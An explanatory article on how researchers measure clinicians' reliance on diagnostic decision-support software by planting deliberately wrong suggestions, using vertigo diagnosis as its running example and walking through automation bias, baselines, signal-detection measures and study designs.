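# Measuring reliance on AI advice with deliberately wrong outputs in clinical decision support

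## Clinical decision support, balance disorders and the problem of telling agreement from deference

A clinical decision support system is software that uses a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, who makes the final decision. It can interpret electrocardiograms, check prescriptions and help identify the causes of dizziness. How much it helps patients depends on whether clinicians accept its correct suggestions and reject its wrong ones. To measure this, researchers often add deliberately wrong suggestions (planted errors) to the output and count how often clinicians follow them. The system's own errors are the wrong suggestions it produces without such intervention.

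A general practitioner sees a woman who has had short spells of spinning for a week. The doctor enters her symptoms, the software correctly suggests benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (BPPV), a common and treatable disorder of the inner ear, and the doctor accepts the suggestion. The software's log has the same entry whether the doctor asked what set off the spells, laid the patient down, watched her eyes and made the diagnosis before looking at the screen, or just read the suggestion and thought it sounded reasonable.

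More cases in which the system is correct do not help distinguish agreement from deference, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion and a perfect diagnostician would both agree with it every time. Blind acceptance can also go unnoticed for a long time when the system is usually right. Feil, Feuerecker and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Capability of an iPad-Based Medical Device (medx)*, tested a diagnostic program on 610 patients at a specialist dizziness clinic in Munich. When the program ranked BPPV first, the specialists' diagnosis was BPPV in 86.6% of cases, so a doctor who accepted each of those suggestions without examining anyone would have been right just as often.

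Now suppose the woman has vestibular migraine and the software still suggests BPPV. Only the doctor who examined her has grounds to object, which is why a wrong suggestion helps distinguish agreement from deference and a correct one doesn't. But accepting the wrong suggestion doesn't prove deference, because the careful doctor might have mistaken the migraine for BPPV without the software. Ruling that out requires an unaided baseline, meaning what the same or comparable clinicians decide on the same cases without the system.

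Researchers who measure doctors' trust in AI usually ask the doctors how much they trust it. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own ratings, 17 observed behaviour, and only six checked whether trust matched the system's accuracy (some did more than one). The reviewers warn against treating a rise in reported trust as evidence of well-placed reliance.

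### What the software puts on the screen

At its barest the output is a single diagnosis. The Munich program, medx, ranks its candidates by probability: the doctor swipes each symptom towards the middle of a field on the screen, and the closer it lies to the middle, the more it counts. Many systems add an explanation, that is, extra material meant to justify the suggestion. The common types are:

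- a confidence percentage, such as "BPPV, 87%"
- a list of the facts that the system used, such as "spells under a minute, brought on by rolling over in bed"
- a heatmap, which colours the parts of a scan or photograph that most influenced the result
- written reasoning in ordinary sentences, which language models produce easily
- citations of guidelines or research papers

These differ in how much they give a doctor to check. A doctor can compare a list of facts with the patient in the room. If the list includes "hearing normal" but the patient keeps asking the doctor to repeat the question, something has gone wrong. The doctor can't check a percentage this way and can only believe it or not. A citation may be genuine but irrelevant to this patient. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) raises the concern that fluent, assured written reasoning conveys more confidence than the output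 deserves, but acknowledges that none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

Strong and colleagues found 53 studies in which explanations or displays of uncertainty figured prominently. In 38 of them, these additions made the output easier to interpret or the diagnoses more accurate. In 22, including some of the same studies, certain formats added mental effort or led clinicians to rely on the system too much. Both results make sense if an explanation can help the doctor judge a suggestion and also make the suggestion more convincing, whether or not it is right. Researchers cannot distinguish these two effects using correct suggestions, because either one raises acceptance.

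### Five causes of vertigo and two bedside tests

Vertigo is the sensation of moving when one is not. Ross, Leemeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective diagnostic accuracy study of history taking and physical examination*, attribute more than 95% of vertigo diagnoses in general practice to five conditions, mostly BPPV and vestibular neuritis.

In BPPV, particles of calcium carbonate come loose in the inner ear and drift into one of the semicircular canals, the fluid-filled loops that sense rotation. Certain head movements then trigger brief spells of spinning. The doctor can treat it on the examination couch by turning the patient's head through a series of positions that lets the particles fall out of the canal. Vestibular neuritis is an inflammation of the balance nerve and typically causes a single attack of continuous vertigo that lasts more than a day, with nausea and unsteadiness.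 Ménière's disease comes in attacks of 20 minutes to 12 hours, with hearing loss, ringing and a feeling of fullness in the ear. Vestibular migraine also comes in attacks, lasting from five minutes to three days, in people with a history of migraine. Only half of the attacks need to include migraine symptoms, so the diagnosis is easy to overlook.

The fifth group consists of central causes, those in the brain. The one doctors fear is a stroke of the brainstem or cerebellum, which can begin with only dizziness and closely resemble neuritis.

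Two bedside tests help greatly in telling these apart, and Tarnutzer, Kerkeni and colleagues (2025) describe both for primary care doctors in *Diagnosis and treatment of vertigo and dizziness*. In the Dix-Hallpike test, the patient sits on the couch with the head turned 45 degrees to one side, and the doctor lays them back until the head hangs about 20 degrees below the horizontal. The doctor then watches for nystagmus, an involuntary rhythmic jerking of the eyes. In the usual form of BPPV, the nystagmus starts after a few seconds, has a twisting component, builds and fades, and ends within 10 to 20 seconds. The trial protocol *DIZZiness treatment through implementation and clinical strategy Tactics-2 (DIZZTINCT-2) project* (2025) notes that physicians sometimes mistakenly call the test positive because the patient feels dizzy, or take any nystagmus as proof of BPPV.

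In the head impulse test, the patient looks at the examiner's nose while the examiner turns the patient's head in small, fast, unpredictable movements. A working reflex keeps the eyes on the nose. If the balance organ or nerve on one side has failed, the eyes move with the head and then jump back. Interpreting the result is counterintuitive and depends on the patient's history. In a patient with continuous vertigo and nystagmus, an abnormal result points towards harmless neuritis and a normal result towards a stroke, although about a fifth of patients with a central cause also have an abnormal result. In a patient whose vertigo comes only on rolling over, a normal result is not a cause for alarm.

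### Why non-specialists want help, and why they may miss its errors

According to Ross and colleagues, a Dutch general practitioner sees about 17 patients with vertigo a year, and more than 80% of such patients never get a referral to a specialist. In earlier research on older patients with dizziness, general practitioners reached a diagnosis in 60 to 64% of cases and an expert panel in 92%. When Ross and colleagues wrote, no one had measured how accurate the recommended tests are in general practice. The evidence came from specialist clinics, which see a different mix of patients.

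Surveys give a similar picture, though few doctors answer them. Zwergal, Mantokoudis and colleagues (2023), in *What is the current status of primary care*, heard from 152 Swiss primary care doctors, under 3% of those they contacted. Only 47% strongly agreed that the head impulse test is important. The typical respondent had no specific diagnosis after the first visit in 35% of acute cases and 50% of episodic or chronic ones. Maquet, Wojtecki and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of diagnostic reasoning in acute vertigo using vignette-based tools*, tested French doctors and students on vignettes, which are short written patient cases. The 173 general practitioners scored 54% on average and the 92 final-year medical students 61%. The exam-like format probably favoured the students, but only 25 of the practising doctors said they felt confident managing acute vertigo.

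Patients' descriptions of dizziness are often unreliable, and scans miss many of the strokes that cause it. *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke* (Seetge and Tarnutzer, 2026) cites a study in which more than half of emergency patients changed their description of the dizziness when asked again five to ten minutes later. In patients with dizziness, ordinary CT detects between 7 and 28.5% of strokes, and early MRI misses roughly one in five strokes in the posterior circulation, which supplies the brainstem and cerebellum. In one group of 465 stroke patients described in the paper, emergency doctors initially misdiagnosed 37% of strokes in this territory, compared with 16% of strokes further forward in the brain. Misdiagnosis can harm patients by delaying treatment, because drugs that dissolve the clot work only within hours of the stroke.

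Software is appealing for diagnosing balance disorders because much of the diagnosis rests on timing, triggers and accompanying symptoms, which a doctor can type in. Engineers have worked on such software for decades. Kabade, Hooda and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Differential Diagnosis of Vertigo and Dizziness*, describe an early expert system, ONE, that drew on 170 questions about symptoms, history and test results. The EMBalance project later built decision support for the same field.

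The newest systems are conversational. In *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in five Chinese hospitals, where a nurse read its questions to patients and typed in their answers. It worked from the history alone, and its diagnosis matched the specialist's in 140 of 176 patients. The specialists never saw its output, so the study measured accuracy rather than reliance. The system recognised 43 of the 44 patients with BPPV, but it also diagnosed BPPV in at least 12 patients who had something else, six of them with vestibular migraine. None of its 36 errors involved diagnosing a stroke as a benign condition, but this is only limited reassurance because the clinics saw hardly any patients with serious brain disease. The system gave a definite answer every time, even for patients whose diagnosis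 the specialists left open.

An error of this sort is hard to notice. BPPV is the most common answer and is plausible for most people with dizziness, and a general practitioner who is unsure of the eye movements has little basis for rejecting it. Doctors with the most to gain from the software are generally the least able to notice when it is wrong.

It is also hard to define wrong advice for balance disorders. Lu and colleagues had an independent specialist review the records of ten patients with vestibular migraine, and the specialist agreed with the first opinion in only seven cases. A study that counts acceptance of wrong advice needs cases in which the right answer is more certain.

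### Over-reliance, under-reliance, deference and automation bias

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. The software sometimes misdiagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and these errors were its own rather than planted for the study. Clinicians accepted the mistaken diagnoses in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

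Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct recommendation. A general practitioner who has hardly heard of vestibular migraine, sees it on the screen, dismisses it and writes down Ménière's disease has under-relied. (Some papers call this self-reliance, which makes it sound like a virtue.)

Both of those terms describe an outcome that an observer can count. Deference describes a reason for accepting advice: the clinician follows a recommendation because the system gave it, when their own judgement would have led elsewhere. The review *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* gives a clear example from a study of a diagnostic system, in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for the system's wrong advice in 6% of cases. Deference can also help the patient, as when a doctor leaning towards Ménière's disease defers to a correct suggestion of BPPV.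 Over-reliance can happen without deference when doctor and software independently make the same mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice by accepting it without enough checking. The standard example comes from trials described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the alert system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

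### From the cockpit to the clinic

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research. It appears in the full title of a 1996 paper from NASA's Ames Research Center by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. Two years later, in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it by the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished errors of commission, when a person acts on a wrong prompt, from errors of omission, when a person fails to act because no prompt came. Medical studies that plant errors mostly test for errors of commission.

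*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* reports a test of whether an automated aid causes omission errors or whether inattentive people would miss the same events without it. People faced the same events on the same tasks with and without the aid, and the omission errors turned out to come from having it. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it made no error, so removing it would have meant losing that benefit.

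Medicine took up the question later, with prescribing software among the test cases. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, warn that clinicians may leave error-catching to the software. More accurate software is only a partial remedy, because highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias and leaves people less able to catch the remaining failures. The paper also points to experiments in which participants looked up enough information to see that the advice was wrong but followed it anyway. So if the general practitioner with the dizzy patient opens a guideline before accepting the suggestion, an observer still can't be sure that the doctor checked the suggestion.

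## What the rate of following wrong advice measures

Suppose a group of general practitioners works through vignettes of dizzy patients, with a system that suggests one diagnosis for each. The researchers have planted errors in a quarter of the suggestions. The doctors make 400 decisions, and each one falls into one of four cells. (The numbers are made up, and the same ones return below.)

| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
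|---|---|---|
| 300 correct suggestions | 210 (right to accept) | 90 (under-reliance) |
| 100 wrong suggestions | 40 (over-reliance) | 60 (right to reject) |

Each row gives one follow rate. The doctors followed 210 of the 300 correct suggestions (70%) and 40 of the 100 wrong ones (40%).

A single agreement rate is much less useful. These doctors agreed with the system in 250 of 400 decisions (62.5%), but doctors who accepted five in every eight suggestions at random would have the same rate. Researchers still often report agreement rates. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance through behaviour, and eight of them reported how often people agreed with the AI. Thirteen reported over-reliance, eight reported under-reliance, and 16 reported the accuracy of the final decisions.

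### Why overall accuracy is not enough

The doctors in the table handled 270 of the 400 suggestions properly, by accepting a correct one or rejecting a wrong one, so their accuracy is 67.5%. In general:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Here p is the share of suggestions that are correct, H is the follow rate on correct suggestions and F is the follow rate on wrong ones. (H and F stand for "hit" and "false alarm", for reasons that come up below.)

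Very different patterns of reliance can produce the same overall accuracy. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical system that is right 70 times in 100. People initially accept half of its recommendations at random and reach 50% accuracy. With one decision aid, they accept only 30 recommendations, all correct, and reject the other 70, including every wrong one. With a second, they accept 90, including all 30 wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. If the wrong recommendations label strokes as BPPV, people accept none of those labels with the first decision aid and all of them with the second.

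Accuracy also rewards plain acceptance whenever the system is right more than half the time. Doctors who cannot tell correct suggestions from wrong ones accept both at the same rate, A, and the formula becomes:

accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) × A

Some doctors accept a system's advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. If they are choosing between two options and the system is right 70% of the time, each ten-percentage-point increase in acceptance raises their accuracy by four points, even though their judgement hasn't improved. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that such doctors can at best match the system working alone.

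### What the doctors would have decided alone

Some doctors would have made the system's mistake without it. If b is their share in the unaided baseline, then:

deference on wrong advice = F − b

Suppose comparable doctors, working alone on the 100 cases with planted errors, give the right diagnosis 60 times, the system's wrong diagnosis 15 times and some other wrong diagnosis 25 times. Then b is 15%, and deference is 40 − 15 = 25 percentage points. The 25 other mistakes don't count towards b because they couldn't be mistaken for following the system. An example is an unaided doctor who diagnoses Ménière's disease when the patient has vestibular migraine and the system suggests BPPV.

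The subtraction gives a net figure, because a doctor who moves away from the wrong diagnosis after seeing the advice cancels out one who moves towards it. For example, a doctor leaning towards BPPV might become suspicious when the software gives the same diagnosis so readily, look again and find the migraine. The subtraction also requires the two groups to be alike, which researchers can arrange by assigning doctors to them at random.

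A variant divides by the share of doctors who had room to move:

rate of switching = (F − b) ÷ (1 − b)

In the example this is 25 out of 85, or 29%. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used this method to estimate how often people switch when separate groups had worked with and without AI advice. They calculated the rate for each case and set it to zero wherever people had apparently moved away from the advice. This tends to raise the average, because with few answers per case some apparent movement in either direction is chance, and the zeroing removes the negative values but keeps most of the positive ones.

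The follow rate on correct advice needs the same correction, although people ask for it less often. If that rate is 70% and 60% of doctors reach the right diagnosis unaided, the system accounts for only ten percentage points.

### Recording the first answer

Another way to get a baseline is to ask each doctor for a diagnosis, show the suggestion and ask again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this procedure. They leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, since those cases can't reveal reliance. What remains gives two ratios:

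relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. (Self-reliance here is not another name for under-reliance.)

Suppose the doctors in the example had recorded a first answer. On the 300 cases with correct suggestions, their first answer is right 180 times and wrong 120 times. They change 30 of the 120 wrong answers to match the suggestion, so relative AI reliance is 25%. On the 100 cases with planted errors, their first answer is right 60 times and they keep 42 of those answers, so relative self-reliance is 70%. These figures are consistent with the original table, in which the doctors accepted 210 correct suggestions (180 + 30).

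The doctors accepted 40 of the planted errors. In 15 cases they had already written the same wrong diagnosis, and in 18 they gave up a right one. In the other seven they replaced a different wrong diagnosis with the system's, for example changing Ménière's disease to BPPV for a patient with migraine. The doctors also deferred to the system in those seven cases, but neither ratio counts them. This can't happen when there are only two possible answers, because only one of them is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues developed the ratios for simple choices of this kind, and in their experiment people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake.

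Researchers don't agree on which of these events to call over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis distinguish three conventions. Their "traditional" view is based only on the advice and the final decision, so all 40 acceptances count as over-reliance, including the 15 by doctors who had already made the same mistake. Ten of the 22 experiments use it. Another ten use the convention of Schemmer and colleagues, which counts only the 18 abandoned right answers. The remaining two use a "dominance" view, which gives every combination of first answer, advice and final answer its own label, such as "detrimental over-reliance" for dropping a right answer. The same decisions can therefore yield an over-reliance rate of 40% or 30% (18 out of 60), depending on the convention.

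Asking for a first answer has become standard, and 20 of the 22 experiments did so. But this changes the task, because Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI's output appears, and that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. A general practitioner who has just typed "vestibular neuritis" may defend it harder than one who had only vaguely considered it. Studies that ask for a first answer could therefore understate how often doctors defer when the AI's suggestion is on the screen from the start.

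### Discrimination and general willingness to accept

The rates at which a doctor follows correct and wrong advice both depend on discrimination, the ability to accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, and on the doctor's general readiness to accept suggestions. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell signal from noise, separates these two properties.

The theory assumes that each suggestion strikes the doctor as more or less plausible and that the doctor accepts it if the impression passes some threshold. Correct suggestions are more plausible on average, but the two sets overlap, and each forms a bell curve of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves is the discrimination score, d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold is the criterion, c. Accepting a correct suggestion is a hit and accepting a wrong one is a false alarm,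 so the follow rates are all that the calculation needs:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d′ of zero means the doctor accepts wrong suggestions as often as correct ones. The value of c is negative if the doctor leans towards accepting suggestions and positive if the doctor leans towards rejecting them. For the doctors in the example, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(40%) is −0.25, so d′ is about 0.78 and c about −0.14. These values mean the doctors have some ability to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones and a slight tendency to accept.

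That ability may come entirely from already knowing some of the diagnoses. When the system contradicted the doctors' first answer, they switched to correct suggestions in 30 of 120 cases (25%) and to wrong ones in 25 of 85 (29%), which makes d′ slightly negative. All of the 0.78 therefore came from their own first diagnoses, and they could not tell correct suggestions from wrong ones when the system disagreed with them. This is why Berger and colleagues calculate hits and false alarms only from disagreements. Both versions of d′ are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a study should state which one it reports.

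Across ten datasets, four of them medical, Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and in about 20% when it was wrong. These pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63, so these people were poor at judging the advice but also reluctant to take it. Someone who had read only about automation bias would not expect that reluctance.

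In Berger and colleagues' model, a leaning towards accepting AI advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate. A high rate of following wrong advice may therefore result from a sensible policy of leaning towards advice from a more accurate AI.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) press this objection further in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Under the usual definition, accepting advice that turns out to be wrong counts as over-reliance, even when accepting it was reasonable. For example, if the system is right in 90% of similar cases and the doctor in 60%, it is reasonable for the doctor to accept the system's answer, even if it is wrong for this patient. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They compare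 this with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. A person over-relies only if they choose the AI's answer more often than the ideal decision-maker would.

They then split the lost performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the advice too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. The boundary between the two losses is the best score anyone could reach while following the advice as often as the real people did.

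In the example, the doctors get 210 cases right by accepting correct suggestions and 42 by keeping their own answer against wrong ones, so 63% of their 400 final diagnoses are correct. If the vignettes contain enough detail for an ideal judge to know who is right at every disagreement, that judge would get 90%. An ideal judge who could switch only 55 times, as often as the doctors did, would get about 74%. So of the 27 percentage points the doctors lose, about 16 come from following the system too rarely and about 11 from following it on the wrong occasions. By Guo and colleagues' definition, these doctors under-rely on the system, even though they accept 40% of its errors.

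This approach assumes that the person could have known how reliable the system is. A doctor in a planted-error study often can't, because the researchers chose the error rate and may not have disclosed it. Counting over-reliance in the ordinary sense is still compatible with Guo and colleagues' framework, and the count shows how many patients would have received the wrong diagnosis because doctors followed the system's suggestion. Under the framework, though, the count is a poor guide to whether doctors should trust the system less.

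### When an explanation persuades without informing

The persuasiveness of an explanation is the change in the follow rate when researchers add it and keep the suggestions the same. Researchers need to measure this change separately for correct and wrong suggestions. An informative explanation should raise the follow rate for correct suggestions, lower it for wrong ones, or at least increase d′, the distance between the two bell curves. If both rates rise and d′ does not change, the explanation has only lowered the threshold for following a suggestion.

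Suppose the system in the example now adds a paragraph of reasoning to each suggestion. The doctors follow 82% of the correct suggestions and 56% of the wrong ones.

| | Suggestion only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate, correct suggestions | 70% | 82% |
| Follow rate, wrong suggestions | 40% | 56% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.14 | −0.53 |
| Deference on wrong suggestions (15% baseline) | 25 points | 41 points |
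| Accuracy if 75% of suggestions are correct | 67.5% | 72.5% |
| Accuracy if 50% of suggestions are correct | 65% | 63% |

The explanation has made the doctors more likely to accept suggestions but has hardly changed their ability to tell correct ones from wrong ones. It raises accuracy by 12 points when the suggestion is correct and lowers it by 16 when the suggestion is wrong, so whether it helps depends entirely on how often the system is right. If p is the proportion of correct suggestions, the explanation breaks even when 12 × p = 16 × (1 − p), which is when about 57% are correct. A company that tested it with a system that is right 75% of the time could truthfully report that explanations improve accuracy by five points, while researchers who planted errors in half the cases could truthfully report a two-point drop.

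The unaided baseline, b, matters less for measuring persuasiveness than for measuring deference. Because b is the same with and without the explanation, it cancels out of the comparison, and the explanation adds 16 points of deference whatever b is. A study can therefore measure persuasiveness without an unaided group, though it would need one to measure how much people defer when there is no explanation.

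The accuracy figures in the table treat each decision as a yes or no. That works for deciding whether a mole is malignant, because a doctor who rejects a wrong answer has only the right one left. But dizziness has at least five common causes, so a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another. Of the 60 doctors who rejected a planted error in the example, 42 had the right diagnosis and 18 had another wrong one. If the same 70% of rejections lead to the right diagnosis after the explanation is added, the share of correct final diagnoses rises from 63% to 69% when three quarters of the suggestions are correct, and stays at 56% when half are. The break-even point falls to about 48% because some of the doctors whom the explanation misled would have been wrong anyway.

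Accuracy still falls for the patients with planted errors. Unaided doctors diagnose 60% of them correctly, compared with 42% when doctors see the bare suggestion and 31% when they also see the explanation.

Some experiments avoid the problem by not asking participants for their own answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 crowdworkers either use a fact-checking system's verdict or say that the claim needed more research. The clinical equivalent of the second option would be to refer the patient or order a test. This design measures willingness to accept advice quite cleanly, but a rejection can't be scored as a right or wrong diagnosis, so such a study can't show what happens to the patient next.

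A recent experiment produced a pattern much like the one in the invented example. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. A language model advised them, and the researchers chose listings on which it was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical details, written explanations, or both. Participants with the fullest display followed correct advice more often than those with the barest (77.4% against 67.8%), but they also followed wrong advice more often (64.6% against 56.2%). Their accuracy was higher, at 66.9% against 61.8%. The follow rates imply a d′ of about 0.38 for the fullest display and 0.31 for the barest, so most of the gain in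 accuracy came from following the advice more often.

The separate verdicts raised acceptance only when the photographs and the technical details pointed the same way. Agreement looked like confirmation, but it was no evidence that the model was right, because the researchers had arranged the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the two agreed. The participants were laypeople pricing cars, and no group worked without advice, so the 56.2% includes an unknown number who would have misjudged the price on their own.

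In any study with a realistically low error rate, an effect on wrong advice is harder to detect than one on correct advice. Participants in the study by Mishra and colleagues saw three correct verdicts for every wrong one, so the estimate for wrong advice rests on a third as many decisions and is much less precise. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice by a statistically significant amount, but the smaller rise on wrong advice was not significant. This does not show that explanations do no harm when the advice is wrong. A direct test found no sign that the effect of explanations differed between correct and wrong advice.

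### Repeated decisions, particular cases and motives

If the 400 decisions in the example came from 50 doctors who each saw the same eight vignettes, the 100 planted errors were only two wrong suggestions, each shown to 50 people. Treating the decisions as independent gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either side of the 40% follow rate, but the true uncertainty is greater. One vignette may contain an obvious clue that most doctors catch, and the other an error that would fool a specialist, so a third could give almost any result. Decisions by the same doctor also resemble one another, because some doctors accept nearly every suggestion.

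The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each person and each case its own adjustment. Mishra and colleagues fitted one to their 3,840 decisions. The estimated differences in accuracy were practically zero between participants but large between listings. In their model, a decision with a 65% chance of being correct on an average listing would have a chance of about 42% on a listing one standard deviation harder, and 82% on one that much easier. Participants may still have differed in how much they trusted the advice. Someone who accepts everything gains accuracy when the advice is correct and loses it when the advice is wrong, so differences in trust partly cancel out. A model of acceptance would be better for detecting them.

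Planting more errors across more cases would help, as would recruiting more clinicians. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited novices, and about half of the 22 papers mention the limits of testing laypeople on tasks outside their expertise.

How often people follow wrong advice doesn't show why they follow it, whatever statistical model is used. Schemmer and colleagues treat reliance as behaviour, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a person may distrust a bank adviser but conclude that the advice is still the best option. Warren and colleagues note that people may also accept wrong advice by mistake, or because they would rather not be responsible for the decision. A general practitioner with a full waiting room might accept a wrong diagnosis of BPPV for either of these reasons, or because the software has been right all week.

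Even doctors who trust the system can use it in different ways. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) draw on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's distinction between weighing an expert's opinion with the other evidence and letting it replace one's own weighing. A doctor doing the first might have seen ambiguous eye movements, thought the case finely balanced and let the software's advice decide it. A doctor doing the second would have accepted the advice without asking about the eye movements. If both would have diagnosed migraine without the software and both end up accepting BPPV, F − b counts them the same way.

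## How researchers make the wrong advice

How often clinicians follow wrong advice depends partly on how researchers create and present it. A researcher who wants general practitioners to see a wrong diagnosis of BPPV must decide who or what produces it, which patient gets it, how many such errors each doctor sees, when the first one appears and what the doctors know about the system beforehand. Each of these decisions can change how often the same doctors follow the wrong advice.

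### Who or what produces the output

In the simplest method, researchers choose the advice themselves, without any software. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists whether each of 90 chest X-rays called for a follow-up CT scan. Each X-ray came with the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program, but a radiologist on the research team had chosen every result, so the team had full control over which ones were wrong.

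*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people also wrote all the advice, some of which was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice significantly lowered accuracy whether or not it had the AI label. The experiment does not show whether people invent the same kinds of mistakes that software makes.

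Researchers can make the wrong advice more realistic by editing a model's output. The trial registered as *Trust or Verify?* (2025) adds deliberate errors to some of ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Researchers can also reuse mistakes that real software has made, as Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) did in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. Their 18 clinicians, 14 of them medical students, marked every phrase that named a clinical concept in a set of medical notes and chose a label for each from more than 400,000 options. "TNBC", for example, should get the label for triple-negative breast cancer.

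In the first stage, some participants saw ten suggested labels whenever they highlighted a phrase. For one group, the researchers deleted the correct label from a quarter of the harder examples. This group searched the vocabulary 82% of the time when the algorithm itself had missed the right label, but only 73% of the time when the researchers had deleted it. On the altered examples, they found the right phrase and label 53% of the time, compared with 76% in the other groups. Levy and colleagues think that participants had learned which terms the algorithm handled well and were less inclined to search when it failed on one of those. If so, a study that plants errors where the real system seldom fails could overstate how often people would accept its usual mistakes.

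In the second stage, software marked and labelled many of the phrases in advance, and participants could accept, change or delete each suggestion. The software itself got about 15% of the labels wrong. For five participants, the researchers also added wrongly marked phrases copied from the output of two real extraction programs, cTAKES and MetaMap. These participants kept a third of the added phrases, including "sister", which is not a clinical concept, and a fragment that ran across two sentences. Nobody in the other groups marked either phrase, so the unaided baseline for these errors was zero.

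Participants accepted more than 99% of suggestions that were entirely correct. The median participant accepted 17% of the wrong labels, but one accepted 8% and another 58%, with no clear relation to skill at the task. Ten people accepted the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. The suggestions also seem to have made people less thorough at finding phrases that the software had left unmarked. The median participant with suggestions found 58% of these phrases, compared with 74% for the median participant without suggestions. A follow rate doesn't measure this loss because these phrases had no suggestions to accept.

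### How plausible the error is

BPPV is a poor diagnosis for a patient whose vertigo has continued without a break for two days, and many general practitioners would reject it on the history alone. Researchers who use only errors this easy to spot will understate over-reliance. BPPV is a more plausible diagnosis for a patient with vestibular migraine whose spells last a few minutes, but two specialists may also disagree about that patient's diagnosis.

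Bernstein and colleagues' X-rays included both easy and hard cases. Without the supposed AI, the radiologists missed 2.7% of the cancers that it would later call normal, but they wanted an unnecessary scan for 51.4% of the clear X-rays that it would call abnormal. In one of the conditions with AI results, these rates rose to 33.0% and 86.0%. The rates with AI differ by 53 points, but the increases over baseline, which measure deference, are similar, at about 30 and 35 points.

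The result changes when the rate includes only cases where radiologists could have switched to the wrong advice. They switched in 31% of those cases when the advice missed a cancer and 71% when it recommended an unnecessary scan. Wrong advice may be more persuasive when the image is ambiguous, or radiologists may find it easier to order an extra scan than to dismiss a cancer. The study can't separate these explanations with only 12 planted errors and five radiologists in the analysis.

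### Borderline errors in emergency care

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave deliberately wrong advice on borderline decisions so that the mistakes would look realistic. The decisions were whether an injured child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. The researchers used statistical risk models to find 28 borderline cases in the records of a children's hospital. Two physicians independently judged which children had needed blood, and the team dropped four cases on which the physicians disagreed, then chose 12 of the rest. For neurosurgery, the team counted whatever treatment the patient had received as the right decision, which assumes that the surgeons were right.

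Thirty-five clinicians from six hospital systems listened to each case for about 90 seconds and had another 30 seconds to finish answering. Three cases came with no support and three with a display that summarised the findings. In the other six, the display also gave a recommendation on each of the two treatments once the recording ended. Each participant was due to receive 12 recommendations, nine correct and three wrong. The researchers wanted enough errors to study over-reliance but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system.

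The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support. The summary alone did not significantly improve decisions, and adding recommendations to it did not significantly improve them further. The researchers found no difference in clinicians' accuracy between correct and wrong recommendations, but this does not necessarily mean that the clinicians caught the errors.

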